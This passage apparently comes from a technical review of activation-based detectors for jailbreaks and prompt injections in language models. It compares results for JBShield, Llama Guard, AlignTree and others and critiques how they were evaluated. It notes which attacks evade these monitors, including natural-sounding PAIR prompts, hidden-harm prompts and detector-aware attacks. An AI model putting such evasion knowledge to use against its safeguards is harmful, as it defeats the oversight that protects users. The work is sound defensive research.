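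No single definition of "accuracy" fits all the published figures. The entry for PAIR on Llama-3-8B gives an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.86, but a detector with that accuracy on a balanced test set can't have an F1 above about 0.81. The two figures are consistent if 0.77 is the detection rate. The same table gives several other methods an accuracy of 0.00, which also fits a detection rate, since a detector that never flags anything would be right about half the time on a balanced set. But with only 10 calibration prompts of each kind, PAIR on Mistral-7B has an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18. Those figures fit only the ordinary meaning of accuracy, and they imply that the detector caught roughly a tenth of the attacks. The averages are still a fair guide to which attacks are easy to detect and which are hard, but readers can't assume that the 5% missing from the average accuracy is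 the share of jailbreaks that get through.

The jailbreaks in this test also include many that don't work. Most attacks have exactly one prompt for each of the 850 harmful requests, so the researchers evidently didn't discard the failures. In a separate test with 50 prompts per attack and no defence, Zulu translations succeeded 48% of the time on Mistral-7B and never on Vicuna-13B. The detector's score of 0.99 for Zulu on Vicuna-13B may therefore come from prompts that posed little threat to that model.

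The benign prompts in the test are also fairly easy to classify, because Alpaca's instructions seldom look like attacks. On harmless role-play, the detector's results varied widely between models.

### Llama Guard, GradSafe and a simpler comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran several other detectors, including Llama Guard and GradSafe, on the same attacks. In an appendix, they also tried a simpler method that uses the same kind of activations but, instead of using a concept direction, compares the new prompt's activation with the benign and harmful averages. The table shows each method's F1, averaged over the five models.

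| Attack | JBShield | Llama Guard | GradSafe | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| GCG | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| SAA | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| PAIR | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DrAttack | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Puzzler | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Zulu | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
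| Base64 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

JBShield clearly outperforms the other methods overall, but not in every case. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard did better against DrAttack (0.91 against 0.80). On Llama-2-7B, GradSafe did better against GCG (0.98 against 0.86), and a plain perplexity filter did better against Zulu (0.95 against 0.91).

The comparison favours JBShield because it had 30 examples of the attack it was tested on, while the other methods had none. GradSafe needs only about four prompts in all. Llama Guard was trained on 13,997, but to recognise harmful content in general rather than these nine attacks. A service that has already collected examples of an attack can reasonably expect an advantage like JBShield's. The table doesn't show what would happen with an attack that nobody has collected examples of yet.

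Llama Guard may have been at a further disadvantage. It takes only text as input, so its scores for the same prompts should hardly depend on which model they target. The in-the-wild, Zulu and Base64 prompts appear to be the same for all five models, and the perplexity filter's scores on the first two sets are identical across models. But Llama Guard's accuracy on in-the-wild prompts is 0.68 for Mistral-7B and 0.41 for Llama-2-7B. The most likely explanation is that it classified the target model's answers along with the prompts. If so, some of its apparent misses are attacks that the model refused, leaving nothing in the answer to flag.

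GradSafe's zeros are also hard to interpret because its threshold may not have suited every model. It detected almost nothing on the two Vicuna models but caught 97% of GCG and 96% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2-7B. A method can rank prompts reasonably well and still flag none of them if its threshold suits a different model. JBShield's thresholds came from each model's own activations. Reporting AUROC for both methods would have shown how well each distinguished jailbreaks from other prompts, independent of the threshold.

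The direct comparison is the most informative of the three because it shows where the concept directions matter. It was already nearly perfect on Base64 and Zulu, where the prompts' unusual form sets them apart, and it beat JBShield on Puzzler, so high scores on these attacks are weak evidence that concept directions are useful. JBShield's large gains are on GCG, PAIR and the in-the-wild prompts. Some of the gain could come from its examples of attacks rather than from the directions, since the direct comparison seems to have used only the benign and harmful averages. Adding an average for the jailbreaks would have made the direct comparison a better control.

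### How many calibration prompts it takes

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of calibration prompts of each kind on Mistral-7B. SAA, Zulu and Base64 stayed at 0.99 throughout. These are the accuracies for the attacks where the number mattered more:

| Prompts of each kind | In-the-wild | GCG | PAIR | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
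| 30 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 to balance performance against the effort of collecting prompts. They attribute the decline on in-the-wild prompts and DrAttack to overfitting, which is odd, since adding examples normally reduces overfitting. Chance may explain part of the decline. The paper gives only one figure for each size, and the notes to the code warn that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts. Several random draws at each size would have shown whether the difference between 0.90 and 0.84 is more than chance.

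Another possible explanation is that the singular vector is sensitive to scatter. In-the-wild prompts vary widely, so a larger sample may contain more unusual prompts that pull the direction away from what the attacks have in common. The thresholds also change with every new sample.

Some of the results rest on little data. Puzzler, for example, has only 50 prompts, so using 30 for calibration leaves 20 for testing, and a single error changes the detection rate by five percentage points. Using all 50 for calibration leaves none, so the accuracy of 0.99 and F1 of 0.66 published for that size can't come from unused Puzzler prompts.

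### In-the-wild prompts that worked on every model

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues used only successful attacks. They collected 100 in-the-wild jailbreaks that an automatic grader judged to have got past all five models, and used 30 for calibration and 70 for testing.

| Model | Accuracy, all in-the-wild prompts | Accuracy, prompts that worked on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.88 |
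| Vicuna-7B | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Four of the models changed by five points or less, which could be chance with so few prompts. Vicuna-13B dropped by 20 points, from the best result to the worst, which is too much for chance alone. The drop suggests that the detector's near-perfect score on this model depended partly on attacks that didn't work. For operators worried about real harm, 0.79 to 0.88 is probably a better estimate for hand-written jailbreaks than the main table's figures. This estimate still assumes that they have 30 similar prompts for calibration.

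### Calibrating on one attack and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector without such examples, calibrating it on one attack and testing it on the others, using only Mistral-7B. Most combinations gave an accuracy above 0.84 and an F1 above 0.86. For AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64, both measures stayed above 0.90 whichever attack was used for calibration. Puzzler was the clear exception, with an accuracy of around 0.75 and an F1 below 0.2.

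These results are better than one might expect, given how much jailbreak directions differ between attacks. One possible reason is that changing the calibration attack changes only the jailbreak condition, while the harmfulness direction and its threshold stay the same. The jailbreak condition may also be fairly easy to satisfy. It measures how a prompt differs from the average plain harmful request, and most disguised requests differ from it in some of the same ways, such as being longer or making the model more inclined to answer. If so, detecting a new attack depends mostly on the harm condition, and the detector should fail when an attack hides the harm. Puzzler, which only hints at its request, fits this prediction.

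The Puzzler figures are hard to explain. An accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 below 0.2 can't occur together on a balanced test set, whether "accuracy" has its usual meaning or refers to the detection rate, so benign prompts must have outnumbered the Puzzler prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Puzzler activates the harm concept to a different degree from other attacks, which leads to more false positives. But a benign prompt's score doesn't depend on which attack it is tested alongside, so a weak harm signal in Puzzler should cause missed attacks instead. The published numbers don't show which kind of error was more common.

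### Knowing the attack family in advance

The main results assume that the detector has been calibrated for the attack it encounters. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that this implicitly requires the defender to know a prompt's attack family before checking it. A real service receives prompts without such labels. Derya and Sunar also found that an attacker who knows the detector can evade it.

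A system could run all nine detectors and flag a prompt if any of them does. This would take little extra computation because the activations are already available, but the jailbreak condition would then do much less to reduce false positives. Suppose the harm condition passes 10% of benign prompts and each jailbreak condition passes 30% of those, independently of the others. One detector then flags 3% of benign prompts, while nine together flag 9.6%, almost as many as the harm condition would alone. Real jailbreak conditions overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but it would still grow with every family added.

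A service could also pool examples from many attacks and compute one jailbreak direction from them. This needs only one pair of thresholds, but it averages over differences between attacks that could help detection when each has its own direction. The transfer results suggest that a pooled direction might work reasonably well on Mistral-7B. The main results don't include one, so they don't directly measure how much worse detection would be if the service didn't know the attack family.

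Zhang and colleagues say that needing only 30 jailbreaks is an advantage, because a defender can collect that many soon after a new attack appears. This is reasonable when a program can generate the attack's prompts on demand. Hand-written jailbreaks are harder to collect, because someone first has to notice them and recognise that they are examples of the same attack.

### The age of the models

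The five models came out between July 2023 and April 2024, and three of them (both Vicunas and Llama-2-7B) derive from Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on future architectures, though they expect it to because any neural network has internal representations to examine. That is a reason to expect some usable signal in a newer model, but not necessarily one that two directions at two layers will capture.

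The results on the five models don't show a simple trend to extrapolate from either. The two Vicuna models had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one of them has the best results. Llama-2-7B had both kinds of training and has the worst. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from later models. It compares JBShield with its own detector on requests that GPT-4.1 rewrote as new scenarios. JBShield's accuracy was 0.66 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.70 on Qwen3-4B, but it was only 0.60 to 0.75 on the five original models too, so the new prompts seem to have mattered more than the age of the model.

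## Detectors that compare several layers or whole distributions

JBShield reduces a prompt to two scores, each from one direction at one layer. Two prompts with the same scores get the same verdict, even if their activations differ in every other respect. Several newer detectors use more of the information in the activations. Some estimate where groups of prompts lie in activation space, and others read several layers and tokens at once. They can catch attacks that a single direction misses, but they need more data to calibrate and may flag prompts that are unusual but harmless.

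### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation $a$ lies from a group's average, in units of the group's own spread. For a group with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the group varies more. If the entries are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, it equals the ordinary Euclidean distance.

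Suppose a detector measures harmfulness at two layers and expresses both scores in standard deviations from the benign average. On benign prompts the two scores usually agree, with a correlation of 0.8. The last column of the table assumes a normal distribution.

| Prompt | Scores | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Benign prompts at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 | 11% |
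| B | (1.5, −1.5) | 2.12 | 4.74 | 0.001% |

A detector that reads only the first layer scores A higher than B, even though A is a fairly ordinary benign prompt. B is extremely unusual because its values at the two layers don't match.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't always improve on a direction. If the benign and harmful groups have the same covariance, the difference between the squared distances to their averages is

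$$D_b^2 - D_h^2 = 2\,w^\top a - \text{constant}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_h - \mu_b)$$

This $w$ is the direction corrected for covariance, so both methods rank prompts identically. In the earlier example, the prompt at $(1.8, -0.2)$ is 1.84 from the benign average and 2.41 from the harmful average, so it passes under either method. Distances provide information that the single direction doesn't when the groups have different covariances, when benign and harmful prompts each form several clusters, or when the detector flags prompts that are far from every known group.

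The drawback is the number of quantities to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with about 33,000 for 256 dimensions and 120 for 15. Detectors therefore compress the activations first. They also use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards one with equal variance in every direction, much like Sadeghi and Becker's partial correction.

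### Why a model of benign prompts flags unfamiliar ones

The simplest detector of this kind models only benign prompts and flags anything too far from them, so it needs no examples of attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of this approach using JailDAM, an earlier detector for models that accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on benign examples only. It flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

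Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on 80% of the visual tasks in MM-Vet. Its AUROC was 0.91 when the other 20% were the benign test prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.71 when they added two kinds of harmless input that the autoencoder had never seen, questions about medical images and plain text instructions. A higher reconstruction error is supposed to indicate an attack, but the average error was slightly higher for the medical questions (0.166) than for the attacks (0.158). The average for the MM-Vet prompts was 0.099.

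The share of flagged prompts that were attacks also fell, from 95% to 57%. Part of that drop comes from adding benign prompts to the test, which gives the detector more chances to raise false alarms. The AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test. JailDAM also takes its features from CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a benign-only detector would do with the chat model's own activations.

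In the original test, Hua and colleagues scored prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from 414 benign prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA and got an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. But all the benign test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the benign and malicious groups were visibly separate on a plot of the activations. The test therefore hardly measures whether a detector can distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar harmless request.

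### Scoring against benign and malicious prompts

Hua and colleagues' Representational Contrastive Scoring measures a prompt's distance to known malicious prompts as well as to benign ones. Suppose that benign activations centre on (0, 0) and malicious ones on (6, 0), both with variance 1 and no correlation. One detector flags anything more than 3 from the benign average. Another flags anything closer to the malicious average than to the benign one.

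| Prompt | Activation | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Difference | Benign-only | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 5.52 | −4.82 | Pass | Pass |
| Unfamiliar benign | (1, 6) | 6.08 | 7.81 | −1.73 | Flag | Pass |
| Familiar attack | (6, 1) | 6.08 | 1.00 | 5.08 | Flag | Flag |
| Unfamiliar attack | (2, −6) | 6.32 | 7.21 | −0.89 | Flag | Pass |

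The contrastive score correctly passes the unfamiliar benign prompt, but it also misses an attack that resembles neither group. With one group on each side and equal spread, its boundary is also no different from a single direction's. The published method uses several groups on each side, which lets the boundary bend. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer using 100 pairs of similar prompts, such as "How do I snipe the best deals on Shopee?" and the same question about sniping a person. Each layer's score combines three measures of how well the activations separate the harmless prompts from the harmful ones.
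2. Train a small network to compress the last token's activation at that layer to 256 numbers. Its training objective keeps prompts from the same dataset together and pushes the benign and malicious averages apart.
3. Compute an average and a shrunken covariance for each training dataset.
4. Score a prompt by its distance to the nearest benign dataset minus its distance to the nearest malicious one:

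$$s(x) = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}} D_d(x) \;-\; \min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}} D_d(x)$$

A second version replaces steps 3 and 4 with a nearest-neighbour comparison. It scales each compressed vector to length 1, then subtracts the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious training prompt from the distance to the 50th-nearest benign one. This version doesn't assume the groups have any particular shape.

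### Results on three vision-language models

The training data consist of 1,000 benign prompts from three datasets and 1,000 malicious prompts, a mix of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The test set has 1,000 benign prompts from three other datasets, including harmless requests from XSTest that sound alarming. Its 900 malicious prompts include two types of attack absent from training: FigStep, which puts the harmful request in an image as text, and images altered by an optimiser. Some of the other malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure jailbreak detection alone.

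The table gives averages over 20 training runs, at the layer where the Mahalanobis version had its highest AUROC. It also includes HiddenDetect, the detector built from refusal words, for comparison.

| Model and layer | Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, layer 16 | Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, layer 16 | Nearest neighbours | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
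| LLaVA-1.6 7B | HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, layer 22 | Mahalanobis | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, layer 22 | Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 18.7% | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | HiddenDetect | 85.4% | 37.3% | 0.799 |
| InternVL3 8B, layer 21 | Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 17.0% | 0.962 |
| InternVL3 8B, layer 21 | Nearest neighbours | 97.5% | 15.5% | 0.926 |
| InternVL3 8B | HiddenDetect | 68.7% | 57.1% | 0.759 |

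The AUROCs are high for a test in which every benign dataset is new to the detector. The false-positive rates are also high, and for Qwen the Mahalanobis version's 24.2% is barely below JailDAM's 27.1% on the same test. The ranking of prompts seems to carry over to new data better than the threshold, because the threshold was set on part of the training data. The results also varied between runs. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version's false-positive rate was 2.8% in the best run. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to the compression network, which has about a million weights but was trained on only 2,000 prompts.

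An operator could apparently set the threshold for a false-positive rate below 1% and still catch most attacks. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.986 would mean a detection rate of about 78% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Such a detector would be useful, but noticeably weaker than a reader might expect from the 97% in the table.

To test the contrastive idea on its own, the researchers gave JailDAM a second autoencoder trained on malicious prompts and scored each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' errors. This raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 and its detection rate from 71% to 93%, but lowered its false-positive rate only from 27% to 24%. At the thresholds they used, the contrast mainly helped catch attacks, although it was meant to reduce over-flagging.

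The compression network matters more on some models than on others. Without it, the Mahalanobis version's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.950 on LLaVA and from 0.950 to 0.810 on layer 20 of InternVL. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one had an even larger effect, lowering the AUROC on LLaVA to 0.738.

The main comparison does not include a detector that uses a single direction fitted to the same 2,000 prompts. The closest baseline, HiddenDetect, used only a dozen prompts to choose its layers. The results therefore show that the whole system works better than the alternatives tested, but not how much of the gain comes from modelling distributions and how much from having more training data.

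Hua and colleagues also tested both versions on an attack unlike any of the known ones, conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. Both versions failed to detect these attacks when the training data had no examples of them. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection, and the detector remained reliable on the original datasets. An operator could therefore update it quickly, but only after finding the new attack.

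The extra computation is small. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version added 0.036 seconds to a pass of 0.638 seconds (about 5.5%), and the nearest-neighbour version added about 4%.

### A 15-number profile across layers and tokens

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar proposed a detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks. Representation Trajectory Verification reads Llama-3-8B at layers 18, 25 and 32 and at the last five tokens. At each of these 15 places, it computes the cosine between the activation and that layer's refusal direction:

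$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\ a_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_l$ is the difference of means at layer $l$, and $a_l^{(p)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $p$. The 15 cosines form the prompt's profile. From 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, the researchers compute an average profile and a shrunken covariance for each group. A new prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group:

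$$M(x) = \min\big(D_{\text{harmless}}(x),\ D_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

To target a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flags the prompt if the score is above the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. As with JBShield, plain harmful requests are meant to pass. The detector looks for prompts whose profiles fit neither group, so a jailbreak that still has the profile of a plain harmful request will pass too.

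Derya and Sunar tested it on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the JBShield evaluation, using the same calibration for all nine. JBShield had 30 examples of each attack.

| Attack | Representation Trajectory Verification | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DrAttack | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Puzzler | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Zulu | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| In-the-wild | 0.96 | 0.91 |
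| GCG | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| PAIR | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The comparison is only approximate. The JBShield figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B, so they probably don't come from the same 50 prompts. With samples this small, a perfect score is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 93%, and the 0.58 for PAIR is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 71%.

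Even so, detecting five attacks perfectly without having seen any of them is a strong result, particularly for Puzzler, which JBShield detected less well when Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on other attacks. The detector does worst on PAIR and AutoDAN. Derya and Sunar say that PAIR's natural-sounding prompts have profiles close to those of harmless requests, and suggest also analyzing the prompt's meaning. They consider this a problem for any detector based on activations, which seems too strong because JBShield scored 0.98 on PAIR in Vicuna-13B. Fifteen cosines with the refusal direction leave out most of an activation, and the signal needed to detect PAIR may be in the rest.

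The perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu raise the opposite concern, since the detector may be reacting to the prompts' unusual form. The harmless prompts for both calibration and testing came from Alpaca, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would flag a harmless question in Zulu. JailDAM had the same weakness with medical images. Reducing each activation to cosines with one direction may help by discarding differences in topic, but that needs testing on harmless prompts from other sources.

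The researchers also varied the design, using 164 suffixes optimised to evade JBShield. Twenty prompts per group were enough to detect at least 97% of them, while ten gave 79%, which isn't surprising when each covariance matrix has 120 distinct entries. These tests also separate the effects of layers and tokens:

| Layers | Tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Last five | 0.992 |
| 25 | Last five | 0.946 |
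| 32 | Last five | 0.987 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last one | 0.976 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last five | 0.995 |

Reading five tokens at layer 18 worked better than reading one token at all three layers, so most of the benefit on this attack came from reading more tokens. The result may not hold for the nine standard attacks, and all the experiments used one model. A model with a different number of layers would also need a new choice of layers.

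### Combining refusal scores with non-linear classifiers

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) describes a detector that combines two kinds of measurement. The first is the projection of the last token's activation onto a single refusal direction, taken at every layer. The second is the output of support vector machines with a radial kernel, classifiers that score an activation by its similarity to stored training examples and so can draw curved boundaries. The researchers train one classifier for each layer at each of eight token positions (the first three and the last five), then keep the most accurate ones, half as many as there are layers. A 32-layer model therefore has 32 projections and 16 classifier outputs.

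A random forest uses these 48 numbers to classify the prompt as an attack or not. It averages the results of 50 small decision trees, each of which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers. The threshold is set to limit false alarms, at the risk of missing some attacks.

Goren and colleagues tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured how often attacks succeeded with and without the detector. MalwareGen prompts request malicious code, and PromptInject prompts tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

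| Model | MalwareGen | PromptInject | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91% → 4% | 50% → 41% | 51% → 6% | 48% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% → 5% | 43% → 18% | 14% → 9% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% → 10% | 50% → 40% | 36% → 10% | 6% → 1% |

The detector worked well against PAIR, but its training data included other PAIR and AutoDAN prompts. It was much less effective against PromptInject, which wasn't in the listed training data. On four sets of harmless questions about science and common sense, the three models refused no more often with the detector than without it, though such questions rarely resemble attacks.

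To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained forests on some of the measurements alone. The table gives attack success on MalwareGen.

| Measurements | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal projections only | 89% | 5% | 21% |
| Non-linear classifiers only | 33% | 2% | 26% |
| Projections and linear classifiers | 61% | 7% | 8% |
| Projections and non-linear classifiers | 4% | 5% | 10% |

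Reading one refusal direction at every layer barely protected the small Qwen model, on which 91% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Adding non-linear classifiers helped a lot. On Gemma, though, linear classifiers did slightly better than non-linear ones, and on PromptInject the gap was larger (29% against 40%). Non-linear classifiers are therefore useful on some models, but these results don't support using them by default.

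The detector needs no extra pass through the model, and blocking a prompt saves the time it would take to answer it. Its exact overhead is unclear because the published timings are inconsistent. For 100 harmless PIQA questions on Gemma-3-12B, one timing is 640 seconds and another is 988 seconds.

### Separating the goal of a request from its framing

The natural-sounding attacks that these detectors struggle with usually keep the same goal and change how they present it. Farzam and colleagues try to separate the goal from its framing in the model's activations. They wrote some prompts that vary only the framing and others that vary only the goal. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams might be presented as a scene in a film script, and the framing of a trusted adviser helping a friend might be used with several different goals.

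A small network then splits each activation into a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$, while the chat model itself stays unchanged. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{(v_g^\top v_f)^2} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\lVert \hat{a} - a\rVert^2}$$

where the bars denote averages over prompts. The first term brings together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal, and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing, and pushes the others apart. The second discourages the two vectors from encoding the same information. The third requires that the two vectors together suffice to reconstruct the original activation, with $\hat{a}$ as the reconstruction. The detector, FrameShield, flags prompts whose framing vectors are anomalous.

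FrameShield doesn't have to recognise the harmful topic, which may help when an attack disguises it. But a harmless film script and a jailbreak written as a film script have similar framing, so if goal and framing were perfectly separated, the framing vector couldn't be used to distinguish them. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap between the vectors, partly because a safety check may rely on how goal and framing interact. They also note that the two can't be fully independent, since not every goal makes sense in every framing. They report better detection than existing methods across several model families, with little extra computation.

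### Data, layers and computation

The four methods have different requirements, and their published results come from different attacks and benign prompts, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

| Detector | Data needed | Layers and tokens read | Extra computation | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, plus 100 pairs to choose the layer | One middle layer, last token | 4–5.5% of a pass through the model | LLaVA-1.6 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL3 8B |
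| Representation Trajectory Verification | 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, no jailbreaks | Three layers, last five tokens | 15 cosines and two distances | Llama-3-8B |
| AlignTree | Harmless and harmful prompts, plus PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks | Every layer for the projections (last token), selected layers and tokens for the classifiers | Classifiers and 50 small trees, no extra pass | Nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families |
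| FrameShield | Prompts with controlled changes of goal and framing | Goal and framing are strongest at different layers | One small network and an anomaly score | The five JBShield models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B |

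## Testing on unseen attacks, models and datasets

A detector's score depends heavily on how closely the test prompts resemble the ones used to build it. Published tests vary widely in how close that resemblance is, and a good score on similar prompts is evidence only that the detector works on prompts of that kind.

### Four kinds of test

The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest.

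| Test | What is new to the detector | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual prompts | The activations differ between these collections of prompts |
| Held-out attack family | The attack method | The detector catches some attacks it has no examples of, if the rest of the data stays similar |
| Held-out dataset | The source, with its topics, wording and format | The detector may work on prompts from elsewhere |
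| Detector-aware attacker | Prompts made to avoid this detector | The detector is hard to evade for attackers with the same knowledge and effort |

When researchers test a probe on a random split of their prompts, or by cross-validation, the training and test prompts share the same attacks, benign sources and formatting. The probe can score well by picking up on any of these. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe and an improved one both scored near 1.00 in the usual test. But on clean conversations closely matched to the attacked ones, the standard probe raised false alarms on a median of 80% and the improved one on 17%.

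Detecting attacks from a family left out of training is harder. Kirch and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy in this test, and non-linear probes did not solve the problem. JBShield did better when Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on one attack and tested it on others, though only on one model. Results can also differ greatly between attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests MTK, another detector that uses the model's internal state, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. MTK caught 92.9% of GCG prompts on Llama-2 but only 1.8% of SAA prompts on Vicuna. JBShield detected SAA almost perfectly on Vicuna, but it had been given examples of the attack.

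A test on a new attack family can still resemble the training data in other ways. Hua and colleagues, for instance, trained on two attack families from the JailbreakV-28K collection and tested on a third from the same collection. Farzam and colleagues instead changed the harmful goals and found only a small drop in performance for most models, but the ways of framing a request presumably stayed familiar. The definition of a family also matters, because two role-play attacks with different names and inventors may still look much alike in the activations.

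A held-out dataset differs from the training data in topics, authors and formatting all at once, so testing on it is closer to the conditions when a service starts using the detector.

In the strongest test, the attacker knows the detector. Derya and Sunar reported in May 2026 that such attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average against JBShield on Llama-3-8B, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 0%. Derya and Sunar reported a success rate of at most 7% against their own multi-layer alternative.

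### What a test across models checks

Each model needs its own direction, so researchers who report results "across models" compute a new direction for each model by running the contrast set through it. A test on five models is therefore five tests of the method, and a good average suggests that the method is worth trying on another model.

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested whether a detector's settings carry over to a new model. Their detector finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among stored training activations, computes the share that are malicious, and averages this share over a range of layers. They chose the number of neighbours, the amount of compression and the range of layers on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-Vision, then applied the same settings to Gemma-4-E2B. They still had to store Gemma-4-E2B's own activations for a training set of about 65,000 text and image prompts.

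With the old threshold, F1 on Gemma-4 was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Resetting only the threshold raised these to 0.79 and 0.98, so the settings other than the threshold carried over fairly well, at least for images. But on a third model, SmolVLM2, none of the shared settings that Azov and colleagues tried kept the false-positive rate on the validation data at or below their limit of 0.1%.

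### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) has the most thorough test on new datasets. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections hidden in emails and tool responses, and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign prompts range from general instructions to business emails from Enron.

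Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on activations from four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations came from the final layer at the last token of the user's message. In each round, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. Fomin merged two password datasets because they share a format, leaving 17 rounds. The table compares the AUROC from this test with the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation.

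| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Holding out the dataset lowers the AUC from 0.996 to 0.912. A benign prompt then outscores a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times as often as in cross-validation (0.4%). A larger model doesn't remove the problem, since a partial test on Llama-3.3-70B gave an AUC of 0.910.

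Part of the gap could come from how Fomin calculated the held-out AUROC, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, pooling lowers the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. But the results for single datasets show that much of the drop is real. Six datasets come with an official test set, and on all six, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the probe hadn't trained on data from the same source. Among the datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

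Detection rates also varied widely between the models included in the average. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks placed in tool responses, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

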